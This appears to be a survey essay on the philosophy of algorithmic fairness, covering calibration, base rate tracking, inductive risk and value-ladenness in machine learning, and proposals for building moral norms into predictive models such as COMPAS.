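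Calibration within groups would also fail if 20% of men and 20% of women with a score of 0.8 reoffended, because the score would be far too high, by the same amount for both groups. Hedden suspects that fairness requires only that the rates be equal between groups, and that whether the score matches those rates is a matter of accuracy. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) treats this equality as a matter of degree, taking the difference between the two groups' actual rates at each score and combining these differences into a weighted sum.

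Calibration can conflict with another popular idea of fairness, that an algorithm should ignore group membership. Suppose the coins had no labels, but everyone knew that all the coins in room A land heads 10% of the time and all those in room B 30%. An algorithm could then give calibrated scores only by using the room. Hedden would look for more information first. If there were none, and only one of the two requirements could be genuine, Hedden would be inclined to keep calibration.

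### Base rate tracking

The philosopher Benjamin Eva proposed a rival standard, *base rate tracking*, in 2022. It requires that

average score of group 1 − average score of group 2 = base rate of group 1 − base rate of group 2

*Individual Fairness, Base Rate Tracking and the Lipschitz Condition* (Eva 2024) defends base rate tracking on the grounds that any difference in how an algorithm treats people needs a relevant and proportional difference between them. On this view, if women reoffend much less often than men, it would be unfair to give both groups similar average scores. A better-known proposal applies the same idea to individuals and requires similar people to get similar scores. Eva objects that somebody must first decide how similar two people are, and that a second algorithm built to measure this could also be unfair.

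Eva thinks an algorithm can be fair without being calibrated. In his example, an algorithm predicts accidents from credit ratings alone, giving drivers with good credit a risk of 5% and drivers with bad credit a risk of 10%. Among young drivers, 3 in 80 have an accident whatever their credit. Among older drivers, 2 in 80 with good credit and 4 in 80 with bad credit have one. The same score therefore corresponds to different accident rates for young and older drivers. But if the four groups are equally large, young and older drivers have the same average score, 7.5%, and the same base rate, 3 in 80. Eva concludes that the errors cancel out and that the algorithm favours neither age group.

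Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, argues that this does little to help an older driver with good credit who gets the same score as a riskier young driver. The older driver does not benefit when the algorithm underestimates the risk of somebody else of the same age. Hedden's standard avoids this problem because it concerns unfairness to individuals, and a benefit to one member of a group does not cancel a wrong to another.

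Stewart, Eva and colleagues (2024) show in *An Impossibility Theorem for Base Rate Tracking and Equalised Odds* that scores calibrated within groups always satisfy base rate tracking, because each group's average score then equals its base rate. The coin algorithm also satisfies base rate tracking, with an average score of 0.5 in each room, so the coin case is no argument against that standard. Hedden did not include it among the eleven criteria he considered.

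Base rate tracking adds a requirement if fairness otherwise demands only the weaker form of calibration, in which a score need not equal the actual rate. According to *Reevaluating COMPAS*, COMPAS satisfies this weaker form, and Eva regards that as insufficient. To see why, suppose that in each of two groups, 50% of people who score 0.9 reoffend, as do 40% of people who score 0.1. If nine-tenths of the first group score 0.9 and the rest score 0.1, and these proportions are reversed in the second group, the average scores are 0.82 and 0.18. Yet 49% of the first group and 41% of the second reoffend. The scores greatly exaggerate the difference between the groups, which base rate tracking rules out.

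Base rate tracking still conflicts with other fairness measures. Stewart and colleagues prove that when base rates differ between groups, an imperfect algorithm cannot satisfy it and also give reoffenders the same average score in each group and non-reoffenders the same average score in each group. Using ratios instead of differences in the formula does not remove the conflict. Nielsen and Stewart (2024), in *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms*, have since proposed another weakening of calibration, called Spanning, which can be satisfied together with these equal averages.

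### Emily's score

Hu mainly objects to the idea that calibrated scores mean the same thing for everyone. A person belongs to many groups at once, and their estimated probability of the predicted outcome may depend on which group is used. Philosophers call the problem of choosing the group the *reference class problem*, and they have no agreed solution. Hu imagines eight equally large groups of people who all have a risk score of 8. The table gives the share of each group with the predicted outcome.

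| | Male | Female |
|---|---|---|
| Black, aged 35 | 80% | 80% |
| Black, aged 20 | 100% | 60% |
| White, aged 35 | 100% | 60% |
| White, aged 20 | 90% | 70% |

The score is calibrated by race and by age, since the share is 80% among Black people, white people, 35-year-olds and 20-year-olds. It is not calibrated by sex, since the share is 92.5% among men and 67.5% among women. The risk for Emily, a 20-year-old white woman, seems to be 80% if we consider only her race, 67.5% if we consider only her sex, and 70% if we use everything in the table. Calibration by race gives us no reason to settle on 80%.

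Computer scientists can calibrate scores in many overlapping groups, but only a perfect predictor can be calibrated in every group. If a predictor makes mistakes, the people it was wrong about form a group for which its scores are off. Hu adds that someone who knew the right group for each person could look up that group's rate and would not need calibration as a reassurance.

If scores are calibrated by race, a judge who knows only a defendant's score learns nothing more about the risk by also learning the defendant's race. A defender of calibration might make this smaller claim, and it is true in Hu's example, but it does not cover a judge who also knows the defendant's sex. Among women with a score of 8, the risk is 70% for Black women and 65% for white women.

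A better answer is that Hedden never said calibration was enough for fairness. Scores that are miscalibrated by race can mislead a judge about people of a particular race, and ruling that out is worthwhile even if the scores mislead in other ways. Hu does not think miscalibration shows that anyone was treated unfairly *because of* their race, since the algorithm combines many facts about a person and does not score them as a member of one group. But Hu allows that calibration might be useful for detecting other kinds of unfairness. Calibration would then be evidence, like the ten criteria that the coin algorithm fails. Hu's objection does not undermine Hedden's argument against those ten, and it also applies to any attempt to use them as a test of fairness to individuals.

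### Whether the case carries over to people

Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues (2022), in *People are not coins*, accept Hedden's claim about coins but deny that it applies to most predictions about people. Anyone can toss a coin a thousand times to find out how it is weighted, but a court cannot release the same defendant that many times, so tools like COMPAS rely on other people's records.

Viganò and colleagues think this makes a moral difference. They compare a car insurer that sets a customer's premium from the customer's own driving with one that also uses the accidents of other people the same age. The second insurer charges the customer for what others did, and so fails to treat the customer as an individual. This is wrong unless something outweighs it, such as preventing a serious harm. Even then, the harm from mistaken predictions may have to fall proportionately on different groups,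 and equal error rates could ensure this. Hertweck (2023), in a summary with the same title, says the team does not dispute Hedden's argument, only its relevance to machine learning in practice.

Hedden's paper includes a version of the case without coins. In it, an algorithm's scores match each person's probability of some real behaviour, such as defaulting on a loan. The algorithm may have learned from data on thousands of other people, and injustice may have shaped the facts it uses. The people are then assigned at random to two rooms. The error rates may differ between the rooms, but the algorithm is surely not unfair to anyone because of their room. So using other people's data does not by itself make equal error rates a requirement of fairness.

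Viganò and colleagues could reply that race is unlike a room, because racial groups have a history of oppression, as Hedden acknowledges. But then that history, rather than the source of the data, would explain why equal error rates matter. They also claim only that some such criterion *could* be necessary for predictions based on other people, and leave open which one. Hedden's version has a weakness too, since it assumes that each borrower has a definite probability of defaulting. This kind of assumption is easy to accept for coins, but for people it runs into the reference class problem.

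### A hiring committee

Lippert-Rasmussen (2024) argues in *Algorithmic and Non-Algorithmic Fairness* that nobody treats a lack of calibration as unfair when people make the judgments, so it should not count as unfair when an algorithm makes them. *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, an earlier version of the argument, gives an example in which 500 men and 500 women apply for a job. Because of past discrimination, 180 of the men are qualified but only 20 of the women. A hiring committee correctly identifies 90% of the qualified and 90% of the unqualified applicants of each sex. It approves 162 qualified and 32 unqualified men, and 18 qualified and 48 unqualified women. As a result, 84% of the men it approves are qualified, compared with only 27% of the women.

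Researchers often test employers for bias by sending out identical applications under male and female names. They would find no bias in this committee, because changing the name on an application would never change the result. To make its approvals equally reliable for both sexes, the committee would have to favour men. If a computer made the same decision as the committee on every applicant, it is hard to see how the computer could be biased when the committee was not.

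These are yes-or-no verdicts, and Hedden already denies that positive verdicts must be equally reliable for every group. But the problem returns if the committee has to state each applicant's chance of being qualified. Because so few of the women are qualified, a woman with an impressive application is less likely to be qualified than a man with an equally impressive one, so calibrated scores would have to be lower for women. Hedden called miscalibration a way of treating people differently because of their group, but Lippert-Rasmussen replies that in this example calibration itself requires different treatment.

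Hedden could recommend that the committee gather more evidence, perhaps by checking work histories, until an applicant's sex no longer helps to predict who is qualified. If that is impossible, the committee has to choose between giving identical applications the same score and making the same score equally reliable for men and women. Hedden leans towards equal reliability, but many people would call it sex discrimination to give a woman a lower score than a man for the same application. Lippert-Rasmussen's conclusion applies only to miscalibration that comes from different base rates, and it does not imply that equal error rates are the right standard instead.

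### The norm in the standard

Once somebody has chosen the target variable and the groups, checking calibration takes only arithmetic. But choosing the groups requires a norm, because statistics alone cannot determine which groups are important. Loi and Heitz (2022), in *Is calibration a fairness requirement?*, focus on socially important groups, such as those based on sex or religion, rather than arbitrary ones, such as people with even house numbers. They also argue that a lack of calibration is discriminatory in some uses and harmless in others, so in their view, judging whether scores are unfair requires knowing what they are used for.

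Calibration also involves a view about how to treat people. *Fairness*, a chapter on algorithmic bias, presents it as a way of treating like cases alike, where the same evidence should lead to the same score. The rule is plausible, but fairness sometimes seems to require ignoring evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of airports, which screen everybody's bags even though some passengers pose more risk than others. Hedden can answer that ignoring evidence in this way is a rule for decisions, and that an airport may treat everyone alike without rating everyone as equally risky. Even so, the coin argument begins with the judgment that the algorithm is fair, which cannot be reached by calculation.

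The norm is narrow, however. People who disagree about who should get loans, or how much inequality a society should accept, can still agree that a score should be equally good evidence about everyone. The norm also doesn't settle what designers should build. Hedden compares the problem to a congestion charge that burdens poor drivers most. The best solution may be to keep the charge and cut taxes for people with low incomes, but if the tax cut is politically impossible, the next best may be to exempt poor drivers. For similar reasons, Hedden accepts that designers sometimes ought to change an algorithm that is already fair.

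## The case that algorithms cannot be free of values

The economists argued that two planners with different moral views would want the same predictive model. Several philosophers doubt this. They claim that anyone who designs a useful algorithm has to make value judgments, however careful or well-meaning they are. This claim is about how algorithms are designed, and it leaves open where norms should go.

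### A test for value judgments

In 2011, Kraemer, van Overveld and Peterson proposed that an algorithm contains an essential value judgment if and only if designers with different values, all else equal, would have a rational reason to design it differently or to choose a different algorithm for the same task. A value judgment here is any view about how things ought to be, or about what is good or bad. If the economists are right about their two planners, the planners' predictive model contains no essential value judgment by this test.

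A program that sorts names alphabetically contains no value judgments, and the same can be true of software that recommends actions. A program might rank flats by price and distance from work, using weights the buyer typed in. "This flat is the best" is a value judgment, but designers with different tastes in flats would have no reason to write the program differently.

Kraemer and colleagues contrast this with software that measures how much blood the heart holds at each stage of a beat. In a magnetic resonance scan, blood looks lighter than muscle, so the program counts the pixels above a certain brightness. But the border between blood and muscle is blurred. If 1,000 pixels are clearly blood and another 200 lie in the blurred band, a high threshold gives an area of 1,000 pixels and a low one gives 1,200. The choice of threshold may therefore change the diagnosis for patients on the borderline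 between healthy and ill. Engineers usually pick a threshold that seems reasonable.

Better measurement would not remove the need for a value judgment. The heart holds a definite amount of blood, so engineers could compare the program with a better measurement and adjust the threshold. But some errors would remain, and the engineers would have to decide which kind was worse. Kraemer and colleagues think that people can reasonably disagree about this. A doctor treating a patient will usually prefer a false alarm to a missed disease, while a scientist studying a whole population will usually prefer the reverse, because later research may build on a false finding. Doctors may also disagree among themselves, since false alarms in breast cancer screening cause great distress.

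Kraemer and colleagues therefore advise designers to let users make such choices where possible, for instance with a switch that sets a preference for false positives or false negatives. Where this is impractical, designers should disclose what they chose. Otherwise a doctor may unknowingly rely on a program that suits a scientist's priorities. This can easily happen when developers reuse a component from another product, because its technical specification seldom shows which type of error it favours.

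Disclosure has limits, though. *Limits of value transparency in machine learning* discusses three ways values enter a system: the choice of problem, inductive risk, and specification gaming, in which a system does well on its assigned measure without doing what its designers wanted. According to the paper, disclosing values afterwards works well only for the choice of problem. Designers can hardly disclose a preference they did not know they had built in, and the paper argues that specification gaming causes serious difficulties even for transparency in advance.

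The switch also changes what the algorithm contains. Once users set the threshold, designers who disagree about false alarms no longer have a reason to write that part differently, so it counts as value-free under the test. This brings Kraemer and colleagues close to the economists, who also leave the norm to whoever makes the decision. Johnson's claim is stronger, and adding a switch would not answer it.

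### Why data are never enough

Johnson first argues that data alone cannot determine a prediction. For example, a program might have three records, in which the inputs 1, 2 and 3 went with the outputs 1, 2 and 3, and have to predict the output for 4. The rule y = x fits the records perfectly and predicts 4. The rule y = x + (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3) fits them too, because the added part is zero for all three inputs, but it predicts 10. A fourth record could rule out one of these rules, but there would always be others that fit.

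Philosophers call this *underdetermination*. Assuming that the future will resemble the past doesn't help choose between the two rules, because both continue a pattern in the records. Anyone who learns from data, whether a scientist or an engineer, needs further assumptions about which patterns to prefer.

These assumptions need not be moral. Douglas's *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science* recounts how philosophers in the first half of the twentieth century distinguished the discovery of scientific ideas from their justification, and reserved justification for reason and evidence. Thomas Kuhn later listed standards for choosing between theories, including accuracy, consistency, breadth and simplicity. The value-free ideal allows standards like these, which are supposed to lead to the truth, and excludes moral and political ones. An engineer who prefers y = x because it is simpler is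 following this ideal. Johnson and defenders of the ideal agree that values influence which problems companies work on, so Johnson sets this aside and focuses on the role of values in the inference itself, where they disagree.

*Machine Learning, Theory Choice, and Non-Epistemic Values* tries to show with a mathematical result, the "no free lunch" theorem, that algorithms cannot be free of values. Roughly, the theorem implies that no learning method is more accurate than any other on average across all possible situations. For example, if three new applicants may each repay or default, there are eight possible combinations of outcomes, and any set of three predictions gets an average of 1.5 right across them. If accuracy gives no reason to choose one method over another, the choice must rest on something else, and the paper argues that every principled choice involves values that do not aim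 at truth.

Sikorski and Liu reply in *Non-epistemic Values and the Automation of Science* that the theorem does not show that all hypotheses have the same average expected error. Sterkenburg (2026) also finds some of the arguments from underdetermination too hasty in *Values in Machine Learning*. Averaging over the eight combinations treats them as equally likely whatever the records show, which amounts to assuming that there is nothing to learn.

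Sterkenburg agrees that learning requires assumptions, but points out that many are factual beliefs about the subject. In 1989 the computer scientist Yann LeCun and colleagues designed a program to read handwritten digits from American mail. They assumed that a feature worth detecting in one part of an image is probably worth detecting elsewhere in it. The assumption greatly reduced the number of rules the program could learn, and the team had good reason to believe it. So underdetermination shows that learning needs assumptions beyond the data, but it takes another argument to show that it needs social values. Johnson offers two, one about the harm that mistakes do and the other about the truth-seeking standards themselves.

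### How much evidence is enough

Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, gave the classic argument from inductive risk. Evidence never proves a scientific hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one must judge that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We should demand more evidence that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of poison than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects.

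Rudner thought the usual arguments for this conclusion were weak. People had pointed out that scientists choose which problems to study and have prejudices like everyone else. Defenders of value-free science could reply that choosing a problem comes before the science starts, and that good scientists try to overcome their prejudices. But if accepting and rejecting hypotheses is part of a scientist's job, then so is judging whether the evidence is sufficient, which makes that judgment harder to dismiss.

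Johnson applies the argument to a program that distinguishes human shapes from other shapes. If the program turns on the lights in an office, an accuracy of 75% would be inconvenient but acceptable. If it prevents a self-driving car from hitting pedestrians, it should be almost perfect. An engineer aiming for accuracy therefore has to ask how much is enough. Johnson also borrows Douglas's point that scientists should consider how much weight other people give to what they say. The developers of a widely used program have even more reason to do so, since its errors can affect far more people.

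In Johnson's view, the COMPAS dispute is partly about inductive risk. Critics of the unequal false positive rates are saying that wrongly labelling Black defendants as dangerous does so much harm that one should be more confident before applying the label. Defenders of the tool also appeal to risk, arguing that judges might make more biased decisions without it.

But the argument from inductive risk does not by itself support equal false positive rates. If false alarms are worse than people thought, the threshold should be higher for everyone, and Chouldechova found a large imbalance at a higher cutoff too. The critics must also claim that a false alarm does more harm to a Black defendant than to a white one. Johnson thinks this is plausible, given how much the American justice system already harms Black people. Even then, the natural conclusion is a higher threshold for Black defendants,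 which might not make the error rates equal.

### Reporting a probability instead

The best-known reply to Rudner is that scientists should not accept hypotheses at all. Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, gives the example of a batch of polio vaccine that is probably free from active virus. The probability might be high enough for a vet who wants to vaccinate pet monkeys, but too low for a doctor who wants to vaccinate children. Accepting the hypothesis that the batch is safe would be wrong for the doctor, and rejecting it would be wrong for the vet. Always applying the strictest standard would be wrong for everyone with less at stake. The problem is worse for scientific laws, because people use them in many different decisions. Jeffrey suggests that the scientist could instead report the probability and let the doctor and the vet each decide.

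This is the same division of labour that the economists made about sixty years later. The makers of COMPAS could defend their product in the same way. According to Johnson, their guide for practitioners describes a five-step procedure in which the tool is used only for the first step, assessment. Court staff interpret the results and make the plans, and they may use the same rating for different decisions.

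Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who determines that a hypothesis has probability p is accepting another hypothesis, that the probability is p. The scientist could be wrong about this too, and so must again decide how much evidence is enough.

Jeffrey answered that scientists should not accept hypotheses about probabilities any more than they should accept other hypotheses. His answer relies on a distinction between having a degree of confidence and accepting a statement about probability. Someone can be 70% confident that it will rain without first accepting the statement that the probability of rain is 70%. If being confident to some degree is not an act of acceptance, Rudner's argument does not apply to it.

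Jeffrey supported the view that scientists should only assign probabilities, but less firmly than later writers often suggest. He wrote that "we seem to have been driven to" it, and admitted that it faced great difficulties. It required a satisfactory theory of how evidence determines probabilities, and he counted Rudner's objection among the most serious obstacles to finding one. It also looked nothing like ordinary science, since physics textbooks present Maxwell's equations without assigning them probabilities. Jeffrey allowed that these difficulties might be fatal, but did not think they could save the opposing view that scientists accept hypotheses.

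Philosophers still disagree about whether Rudner or Jeffrey was right. Henschen (2021), in *How strong is the argument from inductive risk?*, argues that Rudner's supporters have not refuted Jeffrey's objection. Hatchwell (2024), in *Individual values and inductive risk*, argues that scientists should aim for the value-free ideal and avoid inductive risk, because letting values in is in tension with the principles of science ethics. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees with critics that Rudner's argument is flawed but defends his conclusion for scientists who advise policy makers, partly because of how they have to communicate their results. COMPAS illustrates the problem, because somebody had to decide where a "low" rating should end, even though they were not making a decision about a particular defendant.

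Another objection to Jeffrey is that real scientists do not have exact degrees of confidence in everything. Johnson concedes that computers might come closer to this ideal, so an algorithm that only assigns probabilities might be free of values. But this exception would not cover most machine learning systems in use, because they classify people or make decisions.

This is right about whole systems, but the economists never claimed that whole systems were free of values. They want to keep norms out of the predictive model, and this objection would not apply to it.

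A more serious difficulty is that somebody has to release the predictive model. Developers stop testing when they judge the model good enough, and that judgment affects other people, especially if the scores influence judges. When equally well-supported models disagree about an applicant, a developer who releases one has accepted it over the others. Jeffrey could recommend averaging their estimates, but this assumes that the models deserve equal weight. Rudner's argument therefore seems to hold for releasing a model in practice, even if it fails for probabilities themselves.

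### Is simplicity neutral?

Rudner's argument does not depend on whether accuracy and simplicity are free of social values. The philosopher Helen Longino questioned whether they are. She compared Kuhn's standards with others from feminist work on science, such as novelty, usefulness for human needs, and a willingness to recognise many different kinds of things. Some of these conflict with Kuhn's. Consistency favours theories that agree with what scientists already accept, while novelty favours theories that depart from it. If the accepted theories have helped to hide women's oppression, preferring consistency will tend to keep it hidden, whether or not anyone intends this.

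Johnson draws two arguments from Longino. The first is that an engineer who prefers a simple model to a flexible one should be able to justify the choice. Johnson expects the justification to eventually mention what the program is for and where people will use it, and so to depend partly on social considerations. The second is that standards such as simplicity take on the values of the society in which people apply them.

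Johnson illustrates the second argument with the sleeping pill Ambien. American regulators approved it in 1992 with the same recommended dose for both sexes, although men and women metabolise it differently on average. Some twenty years later, researchers found that doctors were prescribing women nearly twice as much as they should. Many women who took the pill at night still had enough of it in their bodies the next morning to impair their driving. A single dose is simpler than two, but researchers had treated the male body as the standard. Johnson concludes that where men are a privileged group, a preference for simplicity will build that privilege into the theory.

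A defender of the value-free ideal could say that this was just bad science. The assumption that one dose suited everyone was false, and better trials would have shown this without any appeal to equality. The blind model in the economists' admissions example had a similar flaw, and the remedy was a more accurate model. Johnson could reply that researchers cannot test for every possible difference between people, so they have to decide which ones are worth looking for, and that concern for women's safety is a good reason to look for this one.

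Sterkenburg uses the philosopher Zina Ward's distinction between the causes of a choice and the reasons for it. Sexism may have led researchers to overlook the difference between men and women, even if none of them would have given it as a reason. If it were enough for values to play some causal role, every algorithm would trivially be value-laden, because somebody thought it worth making. Calling an algorithm value-laden because it affects things people care about would be equally trivial.

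*Machine Learning and the Ethics of Induction* (2026) argues that assuming the world will not drastically change plays an ethical role of its own, because it erodes human agency. That may be a good objection to using predictions about people. But the erosion of agency is an effect of the assumption, and a developer might still make the assumption for purely factual reasons.

One can also reject Longino's argument and keep Rudner's. *Epistemic Values and the Argument from Inductive Risk* defines truth-seeking values as those that help people attain truths, and defends the argument from inductive risk by distinguishing these from other values. On this view, even if simplicity is a good guide to the truth, scientists would still have to decide how bad it would be to get things wrong.

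### Choosing a loss function

Johnson's clearest example from machine learning is the loss function. Designers want this formula to reflect the actual harm of a wrong prediction, but there are many ways to measure harm, and the choice can matter even when it looks technical. For example, three patients might have identical records but care costs of $0, $0 and $9,000. If the loss is the square of the error, the best prediction for each patient is the average, $3,000. If the loss is the size of the error, the best prediction is the middle value, $0.

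For probabilities, a defender of separation has a good reply. Take ten defendants with identical records, three of whom will reoffend. If the model gives them all the score p, the total squared loss is

3(1 − p)² + 7p²

This is smallest when p = 0.3, the actual share of reoffenders. A designer who thinks missing a reoffender is three times as bad as a false alarm would triple the first term. The loss then becomes 9(1 − p)² + 7p², which is smallest when p = 9/16, or about 0.56, and this value is no longer the probability that a defendant will reoffend.

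A court that flags anyone above 0.5 would flag these ten defendants. It would also flag them if it used the true probability of 0.3 and the threshold of 0.25 that follows from the same two costs. The designer can therefore put the norm in either the loss function or the decision rule and get the same decisions.

This reply is weaker when the model is too simple to fit everyone. For example, a model might have to give the same score to 90 people with a 10% risk and 10 people with a 50% risk. If every person's error counts equally, the best score under squared loss is 14%, which is off by 4 percentage points for the larger group and 36 for the smaller one. If the two groups count equally, the best score is 30%, which is off by 20 points for both. Neither score is correct for anyone, and nobody can determine from the data which is preferable. Better data or a more flexible model would reduce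 the problem, but all real models simplify somewhere, so Johnson's conclusion has some force even for models that only produce probabilities.

Sterkenburg also concludes that designers cannot avoid choices that truth-seeking alone leaves open. Some of these have little to do with ethics. LeCun's team, for example, used squared error in the digit reader because their training method could not work with a simple count of mistakes. Sterkenburg leaves open whether such practical reasons belong with moral and social values. The difference matters for fairness because an engineer who picks a formula for practical reasons has not taken a view about whose errors matter more, although the formula may still affect some people more than others. Sterkenburg also doubts that the design of a learning algorithm can be neatly separated from earlier choices about the problem, and thinks it plausible that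 social and ethical considerations enter through those choices.

Sikorski and Liu are more optimistic about value-free inference. They point to Robot Scientist, a system from 2004 that proposes hypotheses, designs and carries out experiments, and interprets the results. They argue that it forms and tests hypotheses using only truth-seeking values. If so, other values may be avoidable in some research. That would not show that they are avoidable in a bail tool, where a mistake harms a defendant or a victim.

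### What follows if values are unavoidable

Johnson argues that if algorithms cannot be free of values, designers have no obligation to make them so, because nobody is obliged to do the impossible. This answers one objection to designers who deliberately make room for moral choices. Johnson's example is a method by Johndrow and Lum that removes racial differences from predictions of reoffending. They chose this goal partly because arrest records are biased, and they left policymakers and ethicists to judge whether it was the right one. If every such algorithm involves values, one cannot reject their method just because it does.

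But an ideal may be worth pursuing even if no one can fully achieve it. Hospitals should try to minimize infections even though they cannot prevent them all, and one could defend neutrality in algorithms the same way. The argument also does not support any particular norm. Johnson doubts, for example, that equal shares of men and women should be rated high risk, since women commit fewer crimes. Johnson expects the right values to vary with context and proposes ethical review boards for machine learning, like those that oversee medical research.

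An algorithm can reflect a value judgment without being unfair. A designer who would rather the heart-scan software raise a false alarm than miss a disease is making a value judgment, but that judgment need not disadvantage any group. To show that an algorithm treats a group unfairly, one has to identify the value at fault and explain how it affects that group.

There may even be moral reasons to keep a value out of the predictive model. *A (Consequence-Oriented) critique of the argument from inductive risk* argues that a concern for bettering society is a reason not to have individual scientists consider social consequences. One danger is that two people will adjust for the same value. Suppose the designer who triples the loss for missed reoffenders gives the resulting scores to a judge. The judge also thinks that a miss is three times as bad as a false alarm, takes the scores for ordinary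 probabilities, and detains anyone who scores above 0.25. A defendant whose true risk is r now has a score of 3r/(1 + 2r), which is above 0.25 whenever r is above 10%. The court will therefore detain people as if a miss were nine times as bad as a false alarm, although neither the designer nor the judge believes this. To correct the mistake, the judge would have to find out what the designer had done.

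## The case for building moral norms into the system

Designers can avoid counting the same value twice by keeping norms out of the predictive model, or by building them in openly so that everyone who uses the system knows which norm it follows and how strictly. The basic reason for building them in is that a system optimised only for other goals, such as profit, is very unlikely to turn out fair (Hertweck, Baumann and colleagues, 2023, *A Justice-Based Framework for the Analysis of Algorithmic Fairness-Utility Trade-Offs*).

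### Putting a price on inequality

Designers can change the training data, the training itself or the output of a finished model, for instance by setting group-specific thresholds. To change the training, they choose a measure of fairness and add it to the quantity that the program tries to make as small as possible:

total = prediction error + λ × gap between the groups

The number λ (lambda) sets how heavily a gap between groups' scores is penalized. Suppose a model is given only which of two groups a defendant belongs to, and that 50% of the first group and 20% of the second will reoffend. The model's scores minimize the prediction error plus λ times the gap. The prediction error is the average squared error in the first group plus the average squared error in the second, and the gap is the difference between the two groups' scores. If λ is 0, the scores are the groups' actual rates, 50%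 and 20%. If λ is 0.1, the scores are 45% and 25%. Once λ reaches 0.3, everyone gets a score of 35%.

A designer can also forbid the gap and look for the most accurate model without one. This is called a fairness constraint, and in the example it again gives everyone 35%. The economists objected to this because 35% is wrong for both groups, and a court that sees only the score can no longer tell the groups apart.

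Hertweck and colleagues also object that the designer has to choose λ before anyone knows how much accuracy or profit has to be given up for a given amount of equality. They prefer to start with a trained model, work out the best decision rules available, and show people how much each rule reduces the decision-maker's benefit in exchange for fairness. Before that, people have to settle what counts as a benefit to the bank and to its applicants, which groups matter, what gives two applicants an equal claim, and whether the aim is equality or helping the worst-off group. This approach leaves the predictive model unchanged, so the economists could accept it.

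### Treating similar people similarly

In 2012 the computer scientist Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed a rule about individuals instead of groups. For any two people x and y,

difference in how the system treats x and y ≤ distance between x and y

The distance measures how different the two people are for the purpose at hand, and the treatment is each person's probability of each outcome. If two loan applicants are 0.1 apart and one has a 90% chance of a loan, the other must have at least an 80% chance. A bank with a sharp threshold will usually break this rule, since applicants with default risks of 29.9% and 30.1% are almost alike but get opposite decisions. To comply, the bank would have to lower the chance of a loan gradually as the risk rises, using a lottery for applicants near the threshold.

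The moral norm is in the measure of distance. Two equally able college applicants might have test scores 100 points apart because only one had a private tutor. A measure based on points treats them as different, while one that allows for tutoring treats them as alike. Dwork and colleagues wanted society to supply the measure, perhaps through a regulator. Engineers could then pursue their client's goals within that rule. The moral and technical work would be separate, even though the finished system would contain both.

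However, somebody has to produce the measure. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (Tan, Hu and Zhang, 2026) left the rule out of a large comparison of fairness methods because such a measure is hard to specify for images. Eva pointed out that the measure could also be unfair itself. And the rule limits only differences, so a bank that refuses every applicant satisfies it.

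### Starting from what justifies inequality

The impossibility results leave designers to choose between measures. Loi, Herlitz and Heidari (2023), in *Fair equality of chances for prediction-based decisions*, offer a principle for choosing. Before picking a measure, one has to say what benefit or harm the decision brings (U), what would justify giving people different amounts of it (J), and which socially important groups might be treated unequally (G). The principle, *fair equality of chances*, is

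E(U | g, j) = E(U | g′, j)

This means that people with an equal claim, j, must have the same expected benefit whether they belong to group g or group g′. Individuals can still be unlucky. For example, an innocent person may be convicted, but the risk must not be 30% for innocent people of one race and 20% for those of another.

The main example is a city that gives families cash to keep children in school. Suppose the only reason that justifies giving a child the cash is that the child would otherwise drop out. Among children who would drop out, the chance of getting the cash must then be the same for every race, and likewise among children who would stay. This amounts to requiring equal error rates across races.

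In another example, a company lets amateurs drive Formula 1 cars and recommends racing only to those it considers safe. Suppose people who were told it was safe have a stronger claim to survive than people who were warned and raced anyway. The benefit is now survival, and the recommendation justifies differences in the chance of it. Drivers who got the same recommendation must therefore be equally likely to survive, regardless of group. This requires the recommendations to be equally reliable for every group, which is close to the standard Northpointe used to defend COMPAS. Loi, Herlitz and Heidari admit that they picked a somewhat unusual moral theory to get this result.

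The principle shows where the two sides of the COMPAS dispute could disagree. If only a person's actual future crime can justify detention, defendants who will not reoffend must have equal chances of staying free, as ProPublica's criticism implies. But someone might think that a high risk, judged on the available evidence, is enough to justify detention. In that case, defendants with the same risk must have the same chance of detention, which a court can achieve with a single threshold. The principle doesn't determine which view of detention is right.

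In some cases it supports neither measure. A loan helps a borrower who can repay it and may ruin one who can't, so the benefit depends on both the decision and the outcome. Loi, Herlitz and Heidari regard cases where a standard measure fits exactly as highly special, so a designer who follows them will often have to write a new measure.

### A norm for the model itself

The philosophers Seth Lazar and Jake Stone disagree with Loi, Herlitz and Heidari's assumption that only decisions can be fair or unfair. In *On the Site of Predictive Justice* (2023), they argue that a predictive model is just only if nobody could make it work better for systematically disadvantaged groups without making it disproportionately worse for advantaged ones.

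One of their examples is exam-monitoring software that works worse for students with darker skin, partly because cameras are designed with lighter skin as the norm. Suppose the software wrongly flags 10% of darker-skinned students and 2% of lighter-skinned ones, and the developers could change these rates to 5% and 3%. The rate would fall by five percentage points for darker-skinned students and rise by only one for lighter-skinned students, so the existing model looks unjust. If the only alternative were a 9% rate for everyone, the rate would fall by one point for darker-skinned students and rise by seven for lighter-skinned students, and the developers could reasonably keep the existing model. The principle gives priority to disadvantaged groups but does not require equal results, and it sets no threshold for what counts as disproportionate.

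Lazar and Stone apply this norm to the model because tools for understanding the world, such as sensors, censuses and medical research, have often treated advantaged people as the normal case and so work better for them. A model with the same fault is partly a product of injustice and helps to sustain it. Developers therefore have reasons to make up for past wrongs and to avoid taking part in continuing ones. These reasons don't depend on what a particular court or bank later does with the scores. This is an answer to Scantamburlo and colleagues, who deny that predictions themselves can be unfair.

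Some differences in performance are worse than others, depending on what caused them, whether the developers could have avoided them and who is using the model. A government that endorses a faulty model does more wrong than a private individual who does so. In Hedden's coin case, the unequal error rates come from an innocent fact about the coins, nothing is at stake and neither room has a history of oppression, so Lazar and Stone agree that there is no injustice. They think the judgment starts to change if the game is repeated, with prizes and penalties, and one room's occupants were already badly off. In their view, the original case leaves out the things that make unequal performance unjust.

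Even if moral norms apply to models, Lazar and Stone reject the idea that developers should build models to make society more just. People often justify a decision by pointing to the prediction behind it, and this becomes circular if the developers built the prediction to produce that decision. Developers who adjust predictions to get good outcomes can also easily start adjusting them for political ends. If engineers build their own idea of a just society into a model, they may bypass the democratic process.

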